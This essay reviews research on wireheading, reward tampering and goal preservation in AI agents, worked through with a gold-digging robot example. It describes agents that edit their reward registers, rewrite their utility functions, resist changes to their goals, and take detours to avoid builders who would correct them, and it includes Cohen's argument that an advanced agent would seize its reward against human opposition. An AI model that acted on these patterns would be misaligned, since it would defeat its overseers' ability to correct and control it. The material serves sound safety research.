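Uncertainty about the goal also gives the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly if it asks them and a 50 per cent chance if it doesn't. Cutting off their messages would make the AI less likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal turns out to be.

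Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to goals is not enough: "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one." He wrote that unless designers are very careful, the goals will become proxies for whichever signals can adjust them, and the AI will pursue those signals.

### How a value learner can deceive itself

Fifteen years later, Everitt and Hutter gave a mathematical example of the failure Yudkowsky had warned about. In their method, value reinforcement learning, an unconstrained agent treats any reward it sees as true utility and so wireheads, as one of their chess examples shows.

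The agent can bring about a neutral position or lose the game. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is bad and a one-third chance that losing is good:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Utility of the neutral position | Utility of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent considers losing on purpose while rigging its sensor to report a reward of 1. It predicts it will then see a reward of 1 in a lost position, which is impossible if losing is bad. It therefore expects to become certain that losing is good, and values the plan at 1. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent loses and rigs the sensor. The agent wants true utility and treats reward as evidence of it, but it has chosen its evidence to support the hypothesis that is easier to satisfy.

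Everitt and Hutter's remedy forbids any action for which the agent's world model and its beliefs about utility predict reward differently. The world model predicts that rigging the sensor this way will certainly produce a reward of 1, but the beliefs about utility give that reward a probability of only one third, so the agent may not do it. Among the permitted actions, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter compare the agent's learning to a search for milk in a fridge. Deciding to open the door should not change a person's belief that there is milk inside, but seeing milk should.

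They also tried the remedy in a simple simulation with 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with either an undistorted reward signal or one of three kinds of distortion. The ordinary agent always chose the distortion that gave the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with an undistorted signal.

The AI in Yudkowsky's example instead avoids the chess agent's mistake by keeping track of who caused the message. Everitt and Hutter wanted a method that would work even when designers cannot tell from an agent's internal states whether it believes it has tampered with its sensors. Designers using their method only need to be able to ask the agent for its two predictions.

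### De Font-Reaulx's hidden quantity

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx applies the evidential account to people and animals. His talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, given at a symposium in May 2026, starts from a puzzle about the two roles that theories of reinforcement learning give reward. Reward is the signal that updates an agent's values, so it should be simple and innate, like the signal that follows a taste of food. It is also what the agent ultimately tries to obtain, so it should be something we could recognise as worth living for.

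De Font-Reaulx rejects two attempts to find one thing that both teaches an agent and is what it wants. Nativism identifies reward with the innate signals themselves. On this view, science and love are only means to those signals, and the best possible life consists of pressing a button that produces them. The goal-based view identifies reward with achieving a person's acquired goals, such as proving a theorem. But acquiring a goal seems to require learning, and learning already requires something to aim at. A theorem also seems too sophisticated to play the same role as calories.

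His own proposal, evidentialism, separates the jobs. A hidden parameter θ (unrelated to the θ in the update formula) determines the "basic value" of each step, and basic value is what the agent tries to obtain. The agent never observes θ. It receives signals whose probabilities depend on θ, and uses them to update its beliefs:

new probability of θ ∝ old probability of θ × probability of the signal, given θ

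It then evaluates each course of action by averaging over the possible values of θ. The usual theory is a special case in which the signal and the basic value are the same number.

De Font-Reaulx compares this with seeing. Light from a distant object produces a signal in the retina, which the brain uses to represent the object's distance, not the retina itself. In the same way, food produces a reward signal, which the brain uses to represent the food's value. Someone who knows that a picture is an optical illusion can discount what it seems to show, and an agent that knows it has manufactured a reward can likewise discount the reward as misleading evidence. Reasoning can also change values directly. In his example, a person who wants a donut reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less.

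The protection against wireheading depends on the agent knowing where the signal came from. De Font-Reaulx points out that an agent can also learn basic value with the simple rule that neuroscientists use to model dopamine, which raises an estimate when results are better than expected. The signal must be correct on average for this to work. If a gold bar has a basic value of 1, a signal that is 2 half the time and 0 half the time works, because the errors cancel out. But the rule takes no account of a signal's source. If the robot writes 1,000 in its register, the rule raises the estimated value of editing the register, just as the policy-gradient formula would. Some other part of the agent has to recognise the false signal and prevent the rule from using it.

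Even an agent that never tampers with anything will learn the wrong values if its signal is systematically misleading. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. It will not learn the true values of foods, even with more experience. Similarly, if the gold robot received a signal of 1 for every brass bar, it would settle on a value of 1 for brass, although the basic value of brass was 0.

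We can check an optical illusion by walking up to the object and measuring its distance, but de Font-Reaulx's theory has no such independent check on whether a signal is misleading about basic value. He defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation, and says that it need not correspond to anything in the world. He argues, for example, that we can explain the behaviour of Kurt, an imagined man who seeks holiness, even if nothing is holy. But if no fact determines what Kurt's basic value really is, it is hard to say that a reward has misled him about it. Designers could supply that fact for a machine by specifying what θ refers to.

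### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's objection

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, also treat reward as information about a goal, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that an agent can never distinguish the reward from what it refers to. If people send a large reward because something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

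Michael Cohen explained the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is. A camera films the number, and a program passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with two models. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models fit the data perfectly.

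The agent can test the distal and proximal models by holding a card with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then follows the card, which refutes the distal model. The opposite result could never occur, because the reward does come through the camera. If the builders use a special button to mark such rewards as invalid, the proximal model can still fit the evidence by equating reward with what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. The agent would then try to control what the camera sees. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives an example equivalent to Plan C, in which an agent rewarded when its camera detects a smile glues a photograph of a smiling person to the lens.

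Cohen listed six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and understands the value of information.
3. It does not begin by considering the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing the models costs little.
5. Its possible actions are rich enough to include some way of seizing control of its reward.
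6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat weaker opponents, such as people trying to stop it, if winning is possible.

The third and fourth assumptions determine whether the agent will run the test. Suppose the gold robot earns 10 points a day by digging, and could earn 1,000 a day by holding up a picture if the proximal model is right. The test takes a day, so the robot forgoes 10 points of digging. Over the following thousand days, the picture would bring an extra 990,000 points. If the robot gives the proximal model a probability of 1 per cent, the test is worth about 9,900 points, and the robot runs it. If the probability is one in a billion, the test is worth about a thousandth of a point, and the robot keeps digging. A robot that cares only about today's reward also has little to gain from the test, so Cohen considers short-sighted agents one possible solution. He has also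 designed a pessimistic agent, which violates the second assumption because it judges each plan by the worst of the plausible models.

The third assumption can fail for an agent that knows only chess, because "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler model than "I am on a planet with a computer that evaluates my games". But an agent that does useful work in the world already has to understand cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

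Cohen also answered Turner's essay, arguing that an agent that plays one new video game after another has to learn what counts as success in each, and can do so only by observing something like the score. It can interfere with whatever it treats as evidence about its goal. He also doubts that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it. He considers evolution a slow and clumsy trainer. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a learning algorithm with a world model could train an agent on imagined situations before they arose.

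His point about video games is strongest for agents that must keep learning what their task is. A robot that only ever collects gold has to learn where the gold is, but not what its task is. Cohen accepts that some agents are like this. He thinks that saying a chess program believes reward comes from winning means the same as saying it just wants to win. In his terms, such a program has an enormous bias towards the distal model. He expects that advanced agents with such biases would be less capable, because they would be sure of things that their experience had left open.

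Part of this argument does not apply to the evidential account. Cohen's two models predict the reward that the agent will receive, and the test with the card refutes one of them. An evidentialist robot instead has hypotheses about what is valuable. It already knows that its reward comes through a camera and a register, so it expects tampering to produce a high figure whether the gold or the signal is what is valuable. Such a test is therefore not evidence against the hypothesis that gold is valuable.

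Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that value lies in the gold and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it lies in the figure in the register. The results of honest digging and of tampering both fit either hypothesis, so neither changes these probabilities. Digging brings ten bars and a reading of 10, so it is worth 10 on either hypothesis. Editing the register is worth nothing if gold matters and 1,000 if the figure does, so its expected value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. The robot therefore edits its register, even though it treats reward as evidence and believes that gold is probably what matters.

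The evidential view must therefore deny the third assumption. The robot will prefer digging only if it gives the signal hypothesis a probability below 1 per cent, or below one in 100,000 if the register can hold a million. De Font-Reaulx in effect excludes the hypothesis by saying that representations of value are never about the reward signal, just as representations of depth are never about the retina. Evolution may have built animals this way. A designer could also exclude the signal hypothesis by allowing only hypotheses about what is in the tray, but would then have to specify in advance that the robot's goal lies in the world, as Dewey and Hibbard do for theirs.

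## What an agent does when it can edit its own counter

Suppose the builders do specify the robot's goal in advance, with a utility function that counts the bars in the tray. The robot has also come to understand its own circuits and can change any of them. What it does next depends on which number it compares when it chooses between plans. It could follow any of these rules:

1. Choose the plan with the highest predicted counter reading.
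2. Choose the plan to which its future self will assign the highest score.
3. Choose the plan whose predicted gold scores highest under the utility function it has now.

In Plan A, the agent digs for gold. In Plan B, it writes 1,000 in the register. In Plan D, which we used earlier to distinguish Dewey's rule from Welch's, it rewrites its utility function so that every outcome scores a million, then does nothing and leaves the tray empty.

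| Plan | Predicted counter reading | Score from its future self | Present utility of the predicted gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: digging | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B: editing the counter | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| D: rewriting the utility function | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Each rule picks a different plan. If only A and B are available, the first rule picks B and the other two pick A. However, the future self's score of 0 for Plan B assumes it knows the tray is empty. If it relied on the register for its count, it would give Plan B a score of 1,000, and the second rule would also pick B over A.

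The third rule, which Dewey's agents follow, is present-goal evaluation. It applies even to futures in which the agent has a different utility function.

A robot following any of the three rules can fairly be said to maximise its utility, so we can't tell from that description whether it will dig. This ambiguity means Welch's argument doesn't prove his conclusion for every agent, because the conclusion follows only for the first two rules. The ambiguity does not show that any particular machine follows the third rule, and a machine that follows the first will do what Welch expected.

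### Why an agent would protect its goal

A robot that follows the third rule also has a reason to stop anyone else from changing its utility function. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. If an agent's utility function changes, its later actions will serve a different goal and may work against the present one, so the change scores badly under the function the agent is using to decide.

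Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books. In his *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists an attempt to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

He expects such systems to protect the instruments that measure their utility as well. This seems right for the gold robot if it uses its register to decide, for example, when a pit is no longer worth digging. A false reading would then make it collect less gold, so it would protect the register instead of inflating it.

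But Omohundro thought some designs were vulnerable to wireheading. He said in the talk that a chess robot whose goal is a large number in its register of games won can simply increase that number, much like the machine with Tyler's prime counter.

He also listed exceptions to his argument. An agent might have an odd utility function that refers to itself, such as one that values the time during which its stored utility function equals zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its function that it never expects to use. Carl Shulman suggested another case, in which an agent gives itself a desire for revenge to deter attackers.

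Suppose a raider will take 50 of the gold robot's 100 bars unless it expects retaliation. Retaliating would cost the robot 70 bars, so the raider can tell that the robot, with its present utility function, would not retaliate. If the robot adds a desire for revenge to that function and lets the raider inspect the result, the raider stays away. The present function counts only gold, so it assigns 100 to making this change and 50 to doing nothing. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality* that an advanced AI might change its goals for similar reasons, such as to bargain, make promises or resist blackmail. Other agents would need to observe at least part of its utility function.

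These exceptions count against the claim that agents always keep their goals, but they don't support Welch. In each case the agent changes its utility function because the change has higher expected utility under its current function. The robot gives itself a desire for revenge to save 50 gold bars, and it would make the same choice even if it never scored highly under the new function.

### The Simpleton Gambit

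Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent foresees how its future self will behave. Heinisch considered what happens with and without this assumption. She imagined a screen that shows the agent its utility function and may show a different one at each step, and she compared three agents:

- Agent 1 pursues the goal now on the screen and acts as if the screen will never change.
- Agent 2 predicts what the screen will show, and adds up the utility of each step according to the function on the screen at that step.
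- Agent 3 scores the whole history by the function that will be on the screen at the end.

A reader proposed a fourth agent in the comments. Agent 4 evaluates the future with its current utility function, but predicts that its later choices will follow whatever function is on the screen at that time.

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) introduced a test for such agents called the Simpleton Gambit. Heinisch describes it as a Faustian deal in which the agent gets maximal utility if it agrees to become a simpleton, an agent that takes the same default action forever.

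Suppose the gold robot has ten days left, digs ten bars a day, and values each bar at 1. At the end of the first day, it can accept the gambit without penalty. It would then stand still for the remaining nine days, and its new utility function would assign each day a value of 100, the highest possible.

| Agent | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 9 × 10 = 100 | 100 | Either |
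| 2 | 10 + 9 × 100 = 910 | 100 | Accepts |
| 3 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 100 | Accepts |
| 4 | 10 + 9 × 0 = 10 | 100 | Refuses |

Agent 1 is indifferent because it wrongly expects to keep digging after the change. Agent 2 accepts here, but its choice depends on how much it would lose by accepting and how much time is left. Suppose accepting also destroyed 1,000 bars already in the tray, which the first day's function counts as a loss of 1,000. With ten days left, accepting would be worth −90, and Agent 2 would refuse. With twenty days left, accepting would be worth 10 − 1,000 + 19 × 100 = 910, against 200 for refusing, so it would accept.

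Heinisch preferred Agent 2 and invited readers to find its flaws. She rejected Agent 1 because it plans for opportunities it predictably won't take, and Agent 3 because it wireheads whenever it can. A reader objected that Agent 2 would also try to acquire easily satisfied utility functions. The commenter who repeated Welch's argument added that the obvious thing for such an agent to do is change the screen. This is a good objection to Agent 2, but it doesn't apply to Agent 4, which never counts the utility a future screen will show.

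LessWrong's wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit* has the same ambiguity. Its claim that "a utility-maximizing agent would accept the gambit" is true of Agents 2 and 3 but false of Agent 4.

A two-step case from the comments shows why Agent 4 needs to predict its own later choices. An agent chooses between A and B twice. Between the two choices, a program changes the agent's utility function in a way the agent can foresee.

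| Choices | Utility before the change | Utility after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

Agent 1 starts with A because it plans to choose A again and get 10. But after the change it prefers B, so it ends up with A and then B, the worst result by its original utility function. Agent 4 foresees the change and starts with B. It will then choose B again, and choosing B twice is worth 1 by the original utility function. The reader compared Agent 4 to a set of agents, one for each possible utility function, playing a game with one another.

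### Proofs about agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned these differences into theorems. At every step in their model, the agent chooses an action in the world and also chooses the policy or utility function that it will have at the next step. They deliberately exaggerate its power by letting it make essentially any change at any time. They then compare three kinds of agent, which are close counterparts of three of the agents in Heinisch's thread:

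| Agent | Utility function that scores a future step | Self that it expects to choose later actions | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either its present or its future self | Agent 2 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Its present self | Agent 1 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Its future self | Agent 4 |

Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the utility of each later step by a further discount γ. For a hedonistic agent, the best policy is to adopt a utility function that gives 1 to everything. The agent then expects a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest total possible, which is 10 if γ is 0.9. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might afterwards care only about surviving to keep receiving this utility, which could make it hard to stop.

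An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in a self-modification. It therefore has no reason to seek or avoid changing itself, and may damage itself by accident.

If the realistic agent's first policy is the best one according to its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are equally good by that function. Suppose the gold robot considers a new policy that is identical to its present one, except that the robot stops work for a day if it sees a red stone. A day's work yields 10 bars, and the robot thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of seeing such a stone. With the new policy, it would collect 0.1 fewer bars on average, so it keeps the old one. The theorem assumes that the agent assigns every possible observation a nonzero probability, so a flaw that could affect its behaviour at the next step always lowers the policy's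 score. The same reasoning applies to each later step.

This improves on an earlier result by Hibbard, who proved that an agent will not modify its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict gain. But under that condition even an ignorant agent leaves its utility function alone, because it sees no gain in changing it. Everitt and colleagues show that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes even when it breaks ties arbitrarily. It can still make useful changes, such as speeding up its calculations. The gold robot could likewise replace its electronic register with a tally wheel, as we would expect if the register is an implementation detail.

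The proof by Everitt and colleagues assumes an idealised agent that knows what each modification would do to it and can find the best policy. It also assumes "modification independence", meaning that neither the agent's utility nor its predictions of what it will observe depend on the modifications themselves. The raider's case breaks this assumption, because the raider behaves differently once the robot has changed its goal.

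A more important limit is that the theorem holds for any original goal. In this model, an ordinary reward learner has a utility function that returns the latest reward. Suppose the gold robot is realistic but has this function, and the register supplies its reward. It will refuse Plan D, because an idle robot beside an empty tray would leave the register at 0. But it will choose Plan B, because its current function returns 1,000 when the register reads 1,000. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about a chess agent that plays through a text interface, where a bug lets it submit a command that changes its utility function to one that always returns 1. A realistic agent would not use the command, because its future self would then play worse chess. But the theorem doesn't rule out the possibility that the agent would alter the chessboard program to receive high reward without winning.

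### Planning for a change of goal or ignoring it

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent, like Yudkowsky's AI that is certain of its goals, will resist correction if its first utility function was wrong. If its designers want its goal to change as it learns, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. If they make it explore even though this lowers its expected utility, it may remove the part that explores.

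In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues consider an agent whose reward is computed by a program that the agent or its users may change. An ordinary reinforcement learner scores each future state by the program that will be running at the time, so it may gain by altering the program. Following an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for a self-rewriting machine, they instead have the agent score simulated futures by its current reward program. Designers can then choose whether the agent plans for later changes to the program or ignores them.

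Suppose a mistake in the gold robot's program makes it count brass bars as gold. The short route to the pit goes past a workshop, where the builders will correct the program if they see the robot. A detour would avoid them but leave time for only nine bars instead of ten. If the builders corrected the program, the robot would ignore the brass and bring back four bars of real gold.

| How the robot plans | Score for the short route | Score for the detour | Choice |
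|---|---|---|---|
| It plans for the correction | 4 | 9 | Detour |
| It ignores the correction | 10 | 9 | Short route |

The first robot avoids its builders and keeps collecting brass. The second expects to bring back ten bars by the short route, but meets the builders and comes home with four bars of gold, the metal they wanted. Everitt and colleagues find the same pattern in a grid world where the agent should gather diamonds, but its program wrongly rewards rocks until the agent visits a user. An optimal agent that plans for changes to its program avoids the user and gathers rocks, while one that ignores those changes gathers diamonds. An ordinary reward learner switches on the reward for both rocks and diamonds and gathers both.

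But a robot that ignores changes to its program also fails to avoid harmful ones. Suppose the builders are replaced by a vandal who would make the robot collect pebbles. The robot that plans for changes now scores the short route at 0 and takes the detour. The robot that ignores changes still scores the short route at 10, so it walks past the vandal. Everitt and colleagues conclude that designers must decide whether it matters more to protect the program from accidents or to let users change it. The agent that ignores changes closely resembles the ignorant agent of the 2016 paper, which presented that agent's indifference to its own future policy as a defect.

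These results also depend on assumptions. The reward program must be private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent might change it to convince others that it will cooperate. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on which program is running. For an agent that plans for changes, the program must also carry no information about what will happen in the world. If it did, the agent might alter the program just to learn something from how its user reacted.

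### Experiments with a blue tile

In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) tested agents that could reach some of their own parts. They used AIXIjs, a program that runs approximate versions of AIXI in small grid worlds. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 squares. An agent searched the grid for a dispenser that gave a high reward with a fixed probability. It received a small penalty for moving and a larger one for bumping into a wall.

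Each grid also had a blue tile. In an existing demonstration, stepping on the tile replaced every later reward signal with the largest whole number the programming language could reliably handle, about 10¹⁶. Majha and colleagues added a version in which the tile instead changed the reward function, so that every state gave the maximum reward. In two other versions, the tile altered what the agent observed.

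Agents with limited computing power did not always discover that they could use the tile. A planner that looks five moves ahead, for example, cannot find a tile six moves away. When Majha and colleagues let the planner look far enough ahead, the agents consistently went to the tile and wireheaded. The experiment therefore supports the warning that an agent's ignorance of how to wirehead prevents it from doing so only until it becomes more capable.

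The experiment by Majha and colleagues provides no evidence that every capable agent wireheads, because all its agents chose plans by the reward they predicted they would receive. It didn't include an agent that scored futures by its original reward function. Such an agent would have had no reason to cross the grid for the version of the tile that changed the function.

They do suggest another way such an agent could fail. If a cleaning robot's reward depends on how tidy it believes the room to be, it might edit its stored beliefs. They are unsure whether a robot that reasons correctly from evidence would do this. The answer seems to depend on which beliefs the robot uses to score the plan. Suppose the gold robot considers storing the belief that the tray holds 1,000 bars. If it scores the plan by what it will believe afterwards, the plan is worth 1,000. If it uses what its present world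 model predicts about the tray, the plan is worth nothing. The choice between present and future evaluation therefore also arises for beliefs.

### Where present-goal evaluation can still fail

Real planners estimate consequences imperfectly, so they can adopt a bad change by mistake. Suppose the gold robot considers 1,000 rewrites of its own program, each of which would reduce its gold by five bars. Its estimates are right except that one time in a hundred it overrates a rewrite by ten bars. About ten of the rewrites will then look like improvements, and the robot will adopt one of them. The risk falls as the robot's estimates improve and rises as it considers more rewrites. Such a mistake leaves the robot with less gold, but it isn't evidence that the robot wanted anything other than gold.

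Hardware faults cause a stranger problem. In some memory chips, rapidly switching two cells can flip the cell between them. Suppose the robot evaluates a plan to paint an elaborate pattern on its shovel, and the calculation happens to disturb its memory in this way, so the evaluator returns a score of 999,999,999. The robot paints the shovel because that plan has the highest score, even though the plan brings no gold and doesn't change the counter.

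Present-goal evaluation gives no protection here, because the fault occurs in the present evaluator while the robot is choosing. If the robot thinks about such faults in advance, it has a reason to prevent them, since a future of painted shovels contains little gold. It could run a second evaluator with a different layout in memory and accept only scores on which the two agree. But a powerful search might find the faulty plan before the robot thinks to take precautions.

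This case brings a present-goal agent closer than any earlier one to Welch's picture of a machine that picks whatever raises the output of its measuring part. But the false score comes from the robot's planning, not from painting the shovel, so a robot that wanted a high score for its own sake would have no reason to do the painting.

A more practical difficulty is that an agent that has to learn its evaluator may resist new values because of its present ones. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, adds that its present values may also lead it to manipulate the learning process. He describes a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to different utility functions, but thinks this design may be too restrictive.

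The reward-tampering paper describes two kinds of learning process that an agent gains nothing by biasing. In the first, as in Yudkowsky's external reference semantics, the agent treats what its builders tell it as evidence about the reward function they intended, which it can't alter. Under assumptions similar to those above, its only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. This could still be unpleasant for the builders, because the agent might learn a lot by interrogating them forcefully. The builders must also specify how likely they are to give each instruction under each possible intention. The agent can't learn these probabilities from experience, because it never observes the intention itself. If the builders get them wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as noise.

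In the second process, the agent pursues the reward function that it would have received if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the workshop and waiting there. The gold robot then gains nothing by deceiving its builders or rewriting the program, because neither changes the reward function it would have received in the workshop. But if the builders correct the robot because they see it digging up a garden, it may ignore the correction, since they would not have made it if the robot had waited in the workshop.

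Everitt and colleagues suggest combining a process that learns the reward function with an agent that ignores later changes to that process. If the learning goes wrong, the builders can replace the process with a program that returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to stop them.

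## Whether an intelligent agent must represent the outcomes it expects

An agent that evaluates plans by its present goal has to predict what each plan would lead to. If every intelligent agent must do this, there may be another argument for Welch's conclusion. The first premise is that an agent can succeed in many different circumstances only if it contains a representation of the outcomes it expects. The second is that this representation steers the agent, because gold it has not yet dug up cannot cause it to do anything. The conclusion is that the agent is really pursuing something inside itself.

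### What the good regulator theorem proves

The best-known support for the first half comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to show that controlling a system requires modeling it. They concluded that the brain, so far as it keeps its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its environment.

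Their theorem concerns a regulator that tries to make outcomes as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes their entropy. Suppose a pump has to keep the water in the gold robot's pit at a steady level. Water flows in slowly or quickly, with equal probability, and the pump can run slowly or quickly. If its speed always matches the inflow, the level never changes and the entropy is 0. If the pump matches a quick inflow but picks its speed at random during a slow one, the level is steady three quarters of the time and falls the rest of the time, so the entropy is 0.81 bits.

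Conant and Ashby prove that an optimal regulator never chooses at random between actions with different outcomes, because favouring one of the outcomes would lower the entropy of the outcomes. It may choose at random between actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count this as needless complexity. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has one fixed action for each state of the system, and they call this rule a model.

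The theorem proves much less than the slogan suggests. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator that just copied its input would count as a model of even the most complicated system. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so it never has to work anything out. The regulator can even take the same action in every state. If the pit had an overflow pipe that kept the level steady whatever the pump did, a pump stuck at one speed would be optimal and would count as a model of the inflow. Low entropy does not mean success either, since a pump that reliably flooded the pit would also score 0. The theorem does not require the regulator to expect anything.

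Wentworth repairs the theorem by having the regulator make a later choice that can depend on what it observed earlier. Suppose a robot surveys a hill in the morning and estimates the chance of finding gold there at either 0.6 or 0.8. In the evening it receives a message about where else it could dig. If the message always offers a river with a chance of 0.5, the robot will choose the hill either way and can forget its estimate. If the message might instead offer a stream with a chance of 0.7, the robot has to remember its estimate, because it should choose the stream if the estimate was 0.6 and the hill if it was 0.8.

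Wentworth proves that under four conditions a regulator must store exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given what the regulator has observed. The regulator must decide optimally, its information must arrive in stages, storage must be scarce enough that it keeps no more than it needs, and it must face a wide enough range of possible problems, depending on the later information. The stored probabilities are a model in the ordinary sense, but few real agents decide optimally or store the bare minimum. Wentworth replaced entropy with expected utility, and was unsure whether an entropy version would hold for a regulator with imperfect knowledge. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves an entropy version for such a regulator.

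Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, take a different approach. Their theorem covers every successful regulator but makes a weaker claim about each. An observer decides which combined states of agent and environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if the agent and environment never leave some set of good states once they are in it. They prove that an observer can interpret any such agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently when it receives new sensory input.

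Suppose, for example, that a thermostat switches a heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off, so its temperature cycles between 19 and 21. When the heater is on, the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, so an observer can say that the thermostat "believes" the temperature is one of these. When the heater is off, the belief is "20 or 21".

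Virgo and colleagues stress that such beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, and that they can be trivial. Their theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has a single belief that never changes. The beliefs of a detective who gradually eliminates suspects are worth taking seriously because they change in complicated ways with what the detective finds out. So every good regulator has a model only in a weak sense, in which a doorstop has one too. Besides, the thermostat's beliefs are about the room's current temperature, not about any outcome it expects.

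### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result in *General agents contain world models* by assuming more about the agent. It must be able to take on many goals, each given as an instruction. A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be joined in a sequence, and the number of them is the combined goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also allow alternatives, such as fixing a machine or finding an engineer to fix it.

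The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The theorem says that anyone who can see how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the probability *P* that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

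Suppose digging in the hill yields gold with probability 0.8. The guarantee tightens as the goals get deeper:

| Goal depth | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

If an agent can achieve even a tenth of the best possible chance of success on very long tasks, it must carry accurate information about its world.

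The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose an experimenter tells the robot to dig in the hill ten times and gives it two ways to succeed. If it first raises its left arm, it must find gold at most *r* times. If it raises its right arm, it must find gold more than *r* times. The chances are:

| *r* | Gold at most *r* times | Gold more than *r* times |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
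| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

A perfect robot raises its right arm until *r* reaches 8 and then switches to its left. The switch shows that it typically finds gold in eight out of ten digs, even though it has never stated a probability. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less exact. The proof assumes that the probabilities never change, so the hill must not run out of gold.

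Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour that varied in length. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

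The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only goals they must achieve at the very next step. An observer cannot work out the probabilities from such an agent's choices. To get gold on its next dig, the robot needs to know only that the hill is more likely than the river to yield gold. It would choose the hill whether the chances were 0.8 and 0.5 or 0.3 and 0.1.

Richens and colleagues also use "contain" in a limited sense. They prove that an agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. A table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would contain a world model in this sense, because one could recover the model by offering the table the same bets. The first half of the argument needs a versatile agent to form an expectation and consult it, but the theorem shows only that the agent must carry information about the results of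 its actions.

### Extensions and objections in 2026

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. The extended theorem also covers agents that can't see the whole state of the world, with a result that Cifuentes finds counterintuitive. Even if the robot's camera shows only grey, the robot can take the better bet on the hill and then wander and dig at random until it has dug there ten times. It must know the odds, but it will never find out whether it won. This works because the goals concern the hill itself and set no time limit. If they concerned only what the camera showed, the robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the hill.

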